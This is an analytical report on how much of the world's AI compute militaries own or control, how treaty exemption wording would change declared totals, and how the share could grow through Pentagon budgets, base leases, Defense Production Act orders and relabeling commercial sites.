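The closest models for an exemption come from laws that regulate AI systems rather than count chips. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* makes explicit that this applies to private companies as well as public bodies. A registry that copied this wording would probably exempt a classified cloud that Amazon runs for the CIA, but it would still cover an ordinary data center with a few Pentagon customers, because the work there isn't exclusively military.

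An exemption for "national security" would be harder to apply than one for "military" use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. In a registry, whether police clusters were exempt would depend on where that line was drawn. The earlier rough estimate for Chinese police cameras was 12,000 H100e, two-thirds of the central estimate for all the compute China's military and intelligence agencies own.

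The Council of Europe (2024) used looser language in its framework convention on AI and human rights. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption and notes that it applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

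A registry that exempted compute "relating to" national defense would leave out far more than one that exempted only compute used "exclusively for" it. A commercial data center that runs one Pentagon chatbot among thousands of civilian jobs does some work relating to national defense, so a government could argue that the broader wording exempted the whole building.

A treaty could also have no exemption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Every country would have 120 days to move all its clusters above 16 H100e into declared facilities. Each country would register its chips' location, type and quantity, with serial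 numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

Military clusters would be on that register too. Article VII(5) allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all, and they concede that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if countries saw those differences as unfair. The United States or China might also be able to block a challenge inspection of its own base, because Article III has a council of the two countries approve these inspections, and the council acts by consensus.

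### Thresholds that exempt a military without naming it

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report large AI clusters and training runs every quarter. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), has no clause about military sites. It would have covered any cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, and any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

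The proposal set the cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second but didn't specify a numerical precision. Reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits. El Capitan peaks at 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8 bits, 13 percent below the threshold, and the others known are much smaller. The rule would have missed every known military machine even without an exemption.

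Private contractors operate the weapons laboratories, so they might have counted as "covered U.S. persons" who had to report. If so, Livermore's contractor would have had to report using El Capitan for a training run above 10²⁶ operations, but not owning or running the machine.

The department promised to keep these reports confidential and had no plan to show them to other countries. It wanted the information partly to make sure that American defense companies could get advanced models. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

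The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold of 16 H100e, which would cover almost everything. Raider, the Air Force machine, is well above it with 47 H100e. The Navy's Narwhal has only 7 H100e, but it would still be covered because the draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and Narwhal's 112 GPUs have at least 1,792 gigabytes in total. The 16 H100s that the Chinese military laboratory asked for would not be covered, because the draft applies only to clusters larger than 16 H100e.

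### The share under three wordings

The undeclared share depends on which of three exemptions a treaty adopts. An "owned-only" exemption covers the owned tier. An "owned-and-dedicated" exemption adds the dedicated tier, including classified clouds, and most closely matches the EU wording. An "any-host" exemption covers every facility where some defense work runs, and a government might read the Council of Europe's wording this way.

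The amounts for the owned-only and owned-and-dedicated exemptions come directly from the national estimates. The any-host exemption needs a new calculation, which starts with the eight companies that agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Of the companies that DefenseScoop lists, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX own very large numbers of AI chips.

The five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but one of them, Meta, isn't on the Pentagon's list. Meta received about 13 percent of Nvidia's 2025 sales, or a little over 1 million H100e. With earlier purchases, it probably had about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world total. Subtracting Meta's share and adding SpaceX's 3 percent gives the Pentagon's suppliers 65 percent. If they have kept that share, they own about 27 million of the 42 million H100e sold by the end of September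 2026.

Many of the hyperscalers' buildings probably host no defense work. Epoch AI says these companies use their computing to serve cloud customers, develop their own AI models, and run products such as search and advertising, but it doesn't know which use is largest. AI developers also fill entire rented sites, as Anthropic does in Indiana.

The central case assumes that a quarter of the suppliers' compute is in buildings with at least one defense job, the low case 5 percent, and the high case all of it. These fractions are guesses. The table also applies them to China's 2.5 million H100e and, for other countries, to about 50,000 H100e at the French developer Mistral and the British research machine Isambard-AI. Foreign militaries' use of American clouds is already counted in the US column.

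| Exemption | United States, H100e | China, H100e | Other countries, H100e | World, H100e | Share of 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned-only | 67,000 (53,000–109,000) | 18,000 (2,000–120,000) | 17,500 (3,200–93,000) | 103,000 (58,000–322,000) | 0.24% (0.14–0.77%) |
| Owned-and-dedicated | 97,000 (58,000–259,000) | 38,000 (3,000–270,000) | 23,500 (3,700–136,000) | 159,000 (65,000–665,000) | 0.38% (0.15–1.6%) |
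| Any-host | 6.9 million (1.4–27 million) | 650,000 (130,000–2.5 million) | 36,000 (6,000–186,000) | 7.6 million (1.6–30 million) | 18% (4–72%) |

Counting chips in operation instead of chips sold makes little difference. About 33 million H100e were probably running at the end of September, which would put the owned-and-dedicated share at 0.5 percent.

Secret holdings could matter more. If the United States and China each hid as much as the earlier ceilings allow, the owned-and-dedicated exemption would cover about 960,000 H100e, or 2.3 percent. With the loosened ceilings, it would cover about 5 percent. Even that is close to the low case for the any-host exemption, so the wording of the clause matters more than almost any amount of compute a government could plausibly be hiding.

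The any-host exemption would also exempt far more compute than defense customers use. GenAI.mil keeps only about 40 H100e busy, but spreading that work over several large data centers could exempt a million chips or more. A company that didn't want to report could exempt all its buildings by placing one small defense job in each. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes it on to its own customers, so a single defense contract with Microsoft might exempt a building that Microsoft doesn't own.

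A military exemption would not hide all the chips it covered, because more than half of the owned-only total is in machines whose chip counts are already public, mainly El Capitan. Leaving El Capitan off a register would hide very little about its size, but inspectors would lose any right to check what it was running.

### What 100,000 H100e could train

Suppose one agency had 100,000 H100e, or 0.24 percent of the world total, in a single linked cluster and trained a model for 90 days. At 40 percent of an H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the calculation is:

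90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.8 million seconds

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is three times the Commerce Department's reporting threshold for training runs and 30 times the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above 10²² operations and ban new training above 10²⁴, and the run would be 300 times that upper limit.

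It would still be well short of the largest runs in late 2026. Developers rarely publish how much compute their runs use, but Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and Scher and colleagues cite research that found frontier training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs now take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Colossus 2, the biggest known site, has 1.11 million H100e and could perform a similar number, 3.4 × 10²⁷, in 90 days.

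The table shows how long three clusters would need at the same 40 percent rate. The largest has 400,000 H100e, the earlier upper limit on what US agencies could be hiding, and assumes that all the chips are in one place.

| Training run | Operations | El Capitan (44,100 H100e) | 100,000 H100e | 400,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold, Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
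| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 16 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 days | 3 days | 18 hours |
| Commerce reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 66 days | 29 days | 7 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 11 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| Largest run in late 2026, estimated | 4 × 10²⁷ | 7 years | 3 years | 10 months |

The estimated times for matching an older model are probably too long, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model as good as Grok 4 would now take about 10²⁶ operations, or a month on 100,000 H100e. To do this, the agency would need staff who knew the current methods, and the best methods are often company secrets.

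A cluster this size would stand out in China even among commercial ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, which works out to about 78,000 H100e.

Training thresholds also don't cover what a military could do with a model it already has. Under the earlier assumptions about model size and efficiency, 100,000 H100e could process about 4 trillion tokens a day, nearly 5,000 times the traffic the Pentagon reported from its AI agents during the Iran war. An agency that got its model from a company could run a very large number of agents on cyberattacks or intelligence analysis and have no training run to report.

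### Why the gap may be tolerable for now

The best argument for accepting a narrow exemption is that no known military cluster could compete with the leading developers. El Capitan, the largest, would need seven years to match the biggest current training run. The rest of the world's military compute is scattered across many agencies and separate networks, which makes it much less useful for training than a single cluster of the same size.

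If military chips are mostly from the H100's generation or earlier, the military share of the world's capacity to run AI agents is also smaller than its share of H100e, because newer chips can run more agents per H100e. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

Governments that refuse to let foreigners count their classified computers might still sign a treaty that covers the other 99.6 percent. The 1963 test ban made a similar exception for underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect, and countries agreed to stop the others.

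This case is fairly convincing for a treaty registry meant to show who could train the strongest models, since the undeclared clusters are too small to change the answer. It is less convincing for a treaty that tracks every run above 10²⁶ operations, because El Capitan could pass that threshold in 66 days if the laboratory gave it no other work.

The case for a military exemption fails completely if the ban is set at 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of only 1,000 H100s could break that ban in 29 days. Los Alamos's Venado or France's EXA1-HE, with fewer than 3,000 H100e each, could do it alone in 11 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. At their thresholds these figures support that argument, so a treaty that strict can't safely exempt even a mid-sized military machine.

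### What a rival would have to assume

The central estimates above are partly guesses, so a government deciding whether to trust an exemption has to consider how much compute the other side could be hiding. Chinese planners would have to allow for about 400,000 hidden H100e in the United States, and American planners for about 500,000 in China. Intelligence agencies on both sides surely know more than the public does, so their upper limits may be tighter.

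At the two ceilings, the exemption would leave out a much larger share of China's AI compute than of America's. An extra 400,000 H100e would be little more than 1 percent of the compute in the United States, while 500,000 would be a fifth of the compute in China. If the treaty limited each country's total, American negotiators would have good reason to object to the exemption.

China would have the stronger objection to an any-host exemption. In the central case, American companies could leave 6.9 million H100e undeclared, more than ten times as much as Chinese companies could. That is nearly three times China's entire stock, so it is hard to see why China would sign an agreement with such an exemption.

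Scher and colleagues predict that if countries volunteered their chips for monitoring, China would assume the United States was hiding some, and the United States would assume the same of China. There would be grounds for suspicion even without a military exemption, since a government willing to cheat could hide chips under any treaty wording. But an exemption changes what happens after someone finds a site. Suppose a satellite reveals an unregistered 80-megawatt data center in Gansu or Utah. Without an exemption, the other side can call it a violation and demand an inspection, but with one, the owner can reply that the site is military, and nobody has a right under the treaty to ask anything more.

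This also makes observation less reassuring. Satellites make it unlikely that a single giant cluster could stay hidden, but an exempt cluster wouldn't have to be hidden, and a picture of the building wouldn't show whether its owner was simulating warheads or training a frontier model.

Some checks could narrow the uncertainty without letting inspectors see classified work. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stationed outside certain former missile factories could weigh vehicles as they left, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that similar monitoring of power use, heat and network traffic around a data center could give some clues. Measuring a data center's power use can put an upper limit on how many chips it has, though not identify the work they do.

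Going by the earlier check against El Capitan, inspectors would have to allow for an error of about a factor of two. Even so, their measurement would greatly narrow the estimate of China's owned and dedicated compute, which currently ranges from 3,000 to 270,000 H100e.

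## Testing how the military share could grow

Military and intelligence agencies now own or reserve about 0.38 percent of the world's AI compute. That share will probably fall to about 0.3 percent by September 2028, even if their holdings triple, because companies are adding chips faster. If Congress funded the Pentagon's largest AI request in full, the share would rise to about 0.75 percent. It would pass 5 percent only if a government took control of large commercial clusters.

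### The $46 billion request

The Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). That total includes the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal program described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* and the $4.2 billion line described in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The rest is operating money for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks.

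| Budget line | Amount | H100e it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal (equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense) | $29.5 billion | 590,000–740,000 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (equipment, DISA) | $4.2 billion | 84,000–105,000 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (operations, DISA) | $12.3 billion | Not converted |
| **Total** | **$46.0 billion** | **670,000–840,000** |

The conversions use the earlier price of $40,000 to $50,000 per H100e for a new data center, including its chips. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* gives another figure, $30.5 billion of equipment for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That appears to be the AI Arsenal plus a $1.0 billion investment fund in the same budget line.

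The money in the two equipment lines would buy at least ten times the 67,000 H100e that US defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies probably own today. If DISA spent all of its $12.3 billion renting chips, it could get another 540,000 to 900,000 H100e for one year. More likely, much of that money would go to electricity, staff and maintenance.

The actual purchase could be larger or smaller, because chips are getting cheaper per unit of computing but guarded buildings with accredited rooms cost more than commercial ones. The AI Arsenal would pay for secure data centers at several sites at once, along with their first GPUs. Other money would go to regional centers near military commands, some of them abroad, and to containerized computers that units could take into the field.

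The Department of War complains in the same document about "fragmented, disconnected" GPU clusters that its offices bought one at a time. That fits the earlier count of fewer than 400 H100e in total across the Pentagon's research machines. The government wouldn't own all of the "sovereign" compute. Some of the money is for capacity that contractors own and operate, which would count as dedicated compute.

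Even at $46 billion, the Pentagon would be a modest customer. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The whole request equals 6 percent of that. Greenberg Traurig's law firm summary, *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, calls the request a multi-year investment. Spread over three years, it would be about $15 billion a year, or 2 percent of the four companies' 2026 plans.

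### What Congress did with it

All $46.0 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the White House wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The other $1.1 trillion of the defense request went through the ordinary annual process. According to Defence Blog, the ordinary part of the request included no money for the $4.2 billion line, which had also received none in 2025 or 2026.

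Leading Republicans doubted the package from early on. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill with defense money was "really not an option," MeriTalk reported in June. By August, three of the four congressional defense committees had written bills that kept to the $1.1 trillion and didn't address the $350 billion. Lawmakers were discussing a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and cover other costs of the Iran war.

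In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate bill does include nearly $69 billion of what the White House requested through reconciliation. The priorities Newsroom America lists for it are the Golden Dome missile defense system, drones and munitions, with no mention of AI infrastructure.

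AI infrastructure made up 13 percent of the $350 billion. If it got the same share of the $69 billion, it would receive about $9 billion, enough for 180,000 to 225,000 H100e. That estimate is probably too high, given the Senate's priorities.

The defense authorization act is unlikely to restore the funding, because it sets policy and recommends spending levels, while the money has to come from an appropriations or reconciliation bill. The House and Senate armed services committees, which write the act, were also among the three committees that had left out the $350 billion by August. The final version could still endorse the AI program, which would help the program in later budgets but would not pay for any chips.

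The Pentagon could also move money from elsewhere. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that without the package the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast" and would have to make trade-offs. He talked about choosing cheaper autonomous weapons over traditional ones. Such trade-offs could also make AI data centers a higher or lower priority.

### Commercial data centers on military land

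A military can bring AI compute onto its bases without buying any. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the armed forces to find suitable sites on their installations and lease them to private data center developers. The Air Force offered land at five bases that October. The Army offered land at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground in January 2026, according to Introl's *Pentagon Solicits AI Data Center Proposals for Four Military Installations*.

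The Army made a larger offer in November 2026. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists nine sites in nine states, again including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

The Army seems to want electricity more than computing. It prefers a power plant with a data center and will consider a power plant alone, but not a data center alone. Developers would have to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid failed (Udinmwen 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*).

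The Army's solicitation, quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), describes these as "commercial power generation facilities and data centers", so a developer could fill a building with ordinary customers. The chips inside would then be claimable, like those of any other American company. If the Army took part of its rent as reserved computing time, that computing time would be dedicated.

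For a treaty, though, the land matters even if the military never uses the chips, because a foreign inspector would need its permission to reach the civilian servers there. A government could also argue that an exemption for military "facilities" covered everything inside the fence. If each of the nine bases hosted a 100-megawatt site, a size chosen only for illustration, they would hold about 650,000 H100e, almost as much as the Pentagon would buy with its two equipment lines. Under that reading of the exemption, the government could leave all of this compute undeclared even if the Army owned none of the chips.

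Few of these buildings are likely to be running by September 2028. Over the past two years the military has identified at least a dozen installations as possible sites, but only two have real deals, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. One is Fort Bliss in Texas, where the investment firm Carlyle has leased land. Developers for the nine new sites haven't been chosen, and most would also have to build a power plant.

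### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to move ahead of other customers. The Act lets it put a priority rating on a contract, which obliges the supplier to fill that order before unrated ones if it can't fill both on time. The Pentagon routinely puts these ratings on contracts for weapons and their parts. The government still pays, and a supplier can sometimes refuse, for example if it doesn't sell the item or the buyer rejects its usual terms.

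The Pentagon could easily buy chips through a rated order. If it ordered 1,000 racks of Grace Blackwells, or about 180,000 H100e, the order would take a little over two days of world output, based on the roughly 80,000 H100e a day that chip makers added in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia's other customers would wait slightly longer, and the Pentagon would own the racks. It would then need somewhere to put them, which was the harder problem for the intelligence agencies in the spring.

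The Pentagon could avoid the shortage of buildings by ordering cloud time. For example, it might require Amazon to reserve 50,000 H100e at an ordinary commercial site for a three-month training run. Those chips would count as dedicated during the run and as claimable again afterward. The act covers services as well as goods, but a company could dispute whether a rating lets the government displace customers who already have contracts.

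The act also gives the president a stronger power, called allocation, to direct how companies distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. This power comes closest to putting a whole fleet of chips under defense direction. Using it in peacetime would be drastic, because the same chips run software for hospitals and banks, as well as the AI developers' own research.

Neither power transfers ownership. The original 1950 act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that authority to lapse in 1953. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law authorized it. China's mobilization law, by contrast, expressly allows requisition after a mobilization order. Congress has to renew most of the American act's remaining powers periodically, which gives it a chance to widen or narrow them.

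The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about $30 billion for "Defense Production Act Purchases". The money would fund loans, purchase commitments and similar support for producers of goods such as critical minerals, missile parts and microelectronics. It wouldn't directly give the Pentagon any AI compute.

### Calling a commercial site vital to defense

A lawsuit in Mississippi shows how a commercial cluster can be labeled military without any change in who owns or runs it. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over gas turbines in Southaven that power Colossus 2, across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed them without permits. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that there were at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. That is about half of Colossus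 2's IT power.

The Justice Department asked in June to join the case and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), argues that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by seeking to cut power to AI work that supports military operations. Its main legal argument is that the executive branch, which enforces federal law, can end a private suit brought under the Clean Air Act, whether or not the military is involved.

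Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the court that xAI's Grok model had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. Grok was one of four models supporting critical missions on Secret and Top Secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*. Stanley also said users of the Maven targeting system processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the Top Secret network, as Terrill (2026) reports in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*.

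Under the earlier central assumptions about model size and efficiency, that traffic of two billion tokens a day would occupy about 47 H100e on average. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100e, more than 20,000 times as many. The tokens were also processed on a classified network, so Colossus 2 probably wasn't processing them.

Stanley's better argument was that losing the power plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train and develop new versions of Grok, including the one made for the government. He also warned that limits on energy or reserve computing capacity could hamper later military use. This is plausible, but any company that sells a model to the Pentagon, including OpenAI and Google, could say the same about every site where it trains models.

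Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but couldn't end it. She called the national security rationale irrelevant to the government's motion, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). In its statement *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the law gave the government the power to end the case.

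The government filed a new claim four days later, asking Brown to declare that the suit couldn't continue over its objection. On October 30 she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case and found that the turbines weren't exempt from air permits as "mobile sources".

By the tests used for the earlier estimates, Colossus 2 is still claimable compute, because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, decides what runs there and could let an inspector in. Counting the site as military would raise the owned and dedicated total from 159,000 to about 1.27 million H100e, and its share of the world total from 0.38 to 3 percent, although the Pentagon would have no more chips than before.

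Keeping a site off a treaty registry might be easier than persuading Brown was. She was applying a law that lets private citizens sue, but under many treaties the executive branch, which filed Stanley's statement, would decide which sites to declare. An exemption for facilities used "exclusively" for defense wouldn't cover Colossus 2, but one for activities "related to" national security interests might, and the US government would already have the supporting evidence on file.

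### What would slow each route

Chip supply only weakly limits American military purchases. In the middle of the estimated range, the Pentagon's equipment money would buy 750,000 H100e, or about nine days of world output at the 2026 rate. A priority rating could shorten the wait. Supply limits China's military much more, because export controls restrict its access to foreign chips and Huawei's production is small.

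Accreditation is slower, as Amazon found with its Secret cloud for contractors. The AI Arsenal would need several secure data centers at once. The Pentagon could avoid some of this by keeping work unclassified. It could also train a model at a guarded commercial site and move only the finished model to a classified network.

Every route that needs a new building also needs power, about a gigawatt for 750,000 H100e at the earlier conversion rate. Local opposition makes new sites harder to find. Cook reports that an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania found that about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. According to In These Times, voters in the midterm elections approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers. Building on military land can avoid some of that opposition, because the public has little access to bases. The Mississippi case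 shows that a site's power supply can be vulnerable even after the site opens.

Congress has the most control over what the military buys and the least over how private compute is labeled. If Congress refuses to fund the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon won't get the data centers, but the Army can still lease land and the Justice Department can still call a private cluster vital to defense. Relabeling requires no chips, accreditation, power or money, so none of these constraints limits it.

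### The military share in 2028

The military share depends as much on the world total as on the military's own plans. The world total grew 2.6-fold in the year to September 2026, and two more years at that rate would bring it from 42 million to about 280 million H100e. Powering that growth would be difficult. The past year's additions needed about 29 gigawatts, assuming they matched the newest sites' 900,000 H100e per gigawatt. Even if new chips did twice as much work per gigawatt, two more years of growth at the same rate would require an average of about 67 gigawatts of additional power each year.

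Doubling each year would need about 35 gigawatts a year, only a little more than the recent pace. It therefore makes a reasonable central case:

42 million × 2 × 2 = 168 million H100e in September 2028

The low case is 110 million, which corresponds to growth of about 1.6-fold a year, and the high case is 280 million.

The scenario in which the request is refused assumes that military and intelligence holdings everywhere grow 1.8-fold a year, the rate at which public supercomputer capacity grew in Epoch AI's dataset from 2019 to 2025. After two years, owned and dedicated compute would rise from 97,000 to about 314,000 H100e for the United States and from 61,500 to about 199,000 for the rest of the world, for a total of about 513,000.

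This scenario assumes that the US agencies get roughly the $9 billion they requested for chips, or that Amazon builds classified capacity before being paid for it, because adding 217,000 H100e would cost $8.7 billion to $10.9 billion at today's data center prices. If the agencies added only one machine the size of El Capitan, the world's military total would be about 340,000 H100e, or 0.2 percent.

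In the **request funded** scenario, Congress reverses course early in 2027 and the two equipment lines pay for 750,000 H100e, all running by September 2028. Adding them to the first scenario gives 1.26 million H100e, a share of 0.75 percent. The construction schedule is optimistic, and if only half of the added chips were running by then, the share would be 0.5 percent.

**Commercial clusters under defense control.** In this scenario, the request fails but the US government takes exclusive use of clusters holding 5 percent of the world's AI compute, slightly less than twice Colossus 2's present share. The government would need priority or allocation orders, or contracts with the same effect.

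| Scenario, September 2028 | Military H100e, central case | Share if world total is 110 million | Share at 168 million | Share at 280 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request refused | 513,000 | 0.47% | 0.31% | 0.18% |
| Request funded | 1.26 million | 1.1% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| Commercial clusters under defense control | 8.9 million | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

If the world's AI compute grows faster, the chips a military has bought make up a smaller share of it. The share barely changes in the last scenario, because a government that takes a fixed fraction of the commercial fleet gets more chips as companies add them. To keep its present 0.38 percent share through purchases and rentals, the world's military sector would have to quadruple its holdings in two years.

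The military share depends most on the fraction of commercial compute assumed to be under defense control. If that fraction were 1 percent, the military share would be 1.3 percent, and if it were 25 percent, the share would be about 25 percent. No plausible change in the purchase scenario has an effect that large. If the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion on data centers and their cost per H100e fell by half, it would get about 2 million H100e, and the military share worldwide would still be only 1.5 percent.

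Uncertainty about how much compute China's military has matters about as much as the Pentagon's request. If China's military already has 270,000 owned and dedicated H100e, as in the earlier high estimate, the same 1.8-fold growth would add about 750,000 H100e to each scenario. That's as much as the central estimate for the AI Arsenal and DISA's equipment combined, and people couldn't learn about it from votes in Congress.

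A funded AI Arsenal could still change what the Pentagon can do. If its 750,000 H100e were in one cluster, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ training operations in 90 days, more than half the estimate for the largest run in late 2026. By 2028 the leading companies would probably be far ahead of that. The plan also spreads the chips over several sites, but even one site with a tenth of them could pass the 10²⁶ threshold in about 39 days.

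### Signs to watch

The final 2027 spending law will show whether Sovereign AI Infrastructure has received any regular appropriations. If the program also appears in the regular part of the 2028 budget request, that would mean the Pentagon had stopped depending on reconciliation to fund it. Construction contracts for secure data centers would come next, and satellite images should show the larger buildings many months before they are ready.

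The terms of the base leases will matter more than the number of sites. Proposals close in January. A lease that reserves computing for the Army would add to dedicated compute, but one that only guarantees backup power wouldn't. A treaty negotiator should also look for terms that let civilian officials enter without the base commander's consent.

A rated order for cloud time would be a stronger warning than a rated order for chips, because it would show that the government was willing to displace commercial users. A renewal of the Defense Production Act that explicitly named AI computing would also be a stronger warning. In Mississippi, Brown still has to rule on the government's new claim, and an appeals court could eventually take a different view of the government's power to end such suits. If the Justice Department makes the same argument for a site whose owner has no classified contract,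 the government will have extended the military label well beyond the computing the Pentagon uses.
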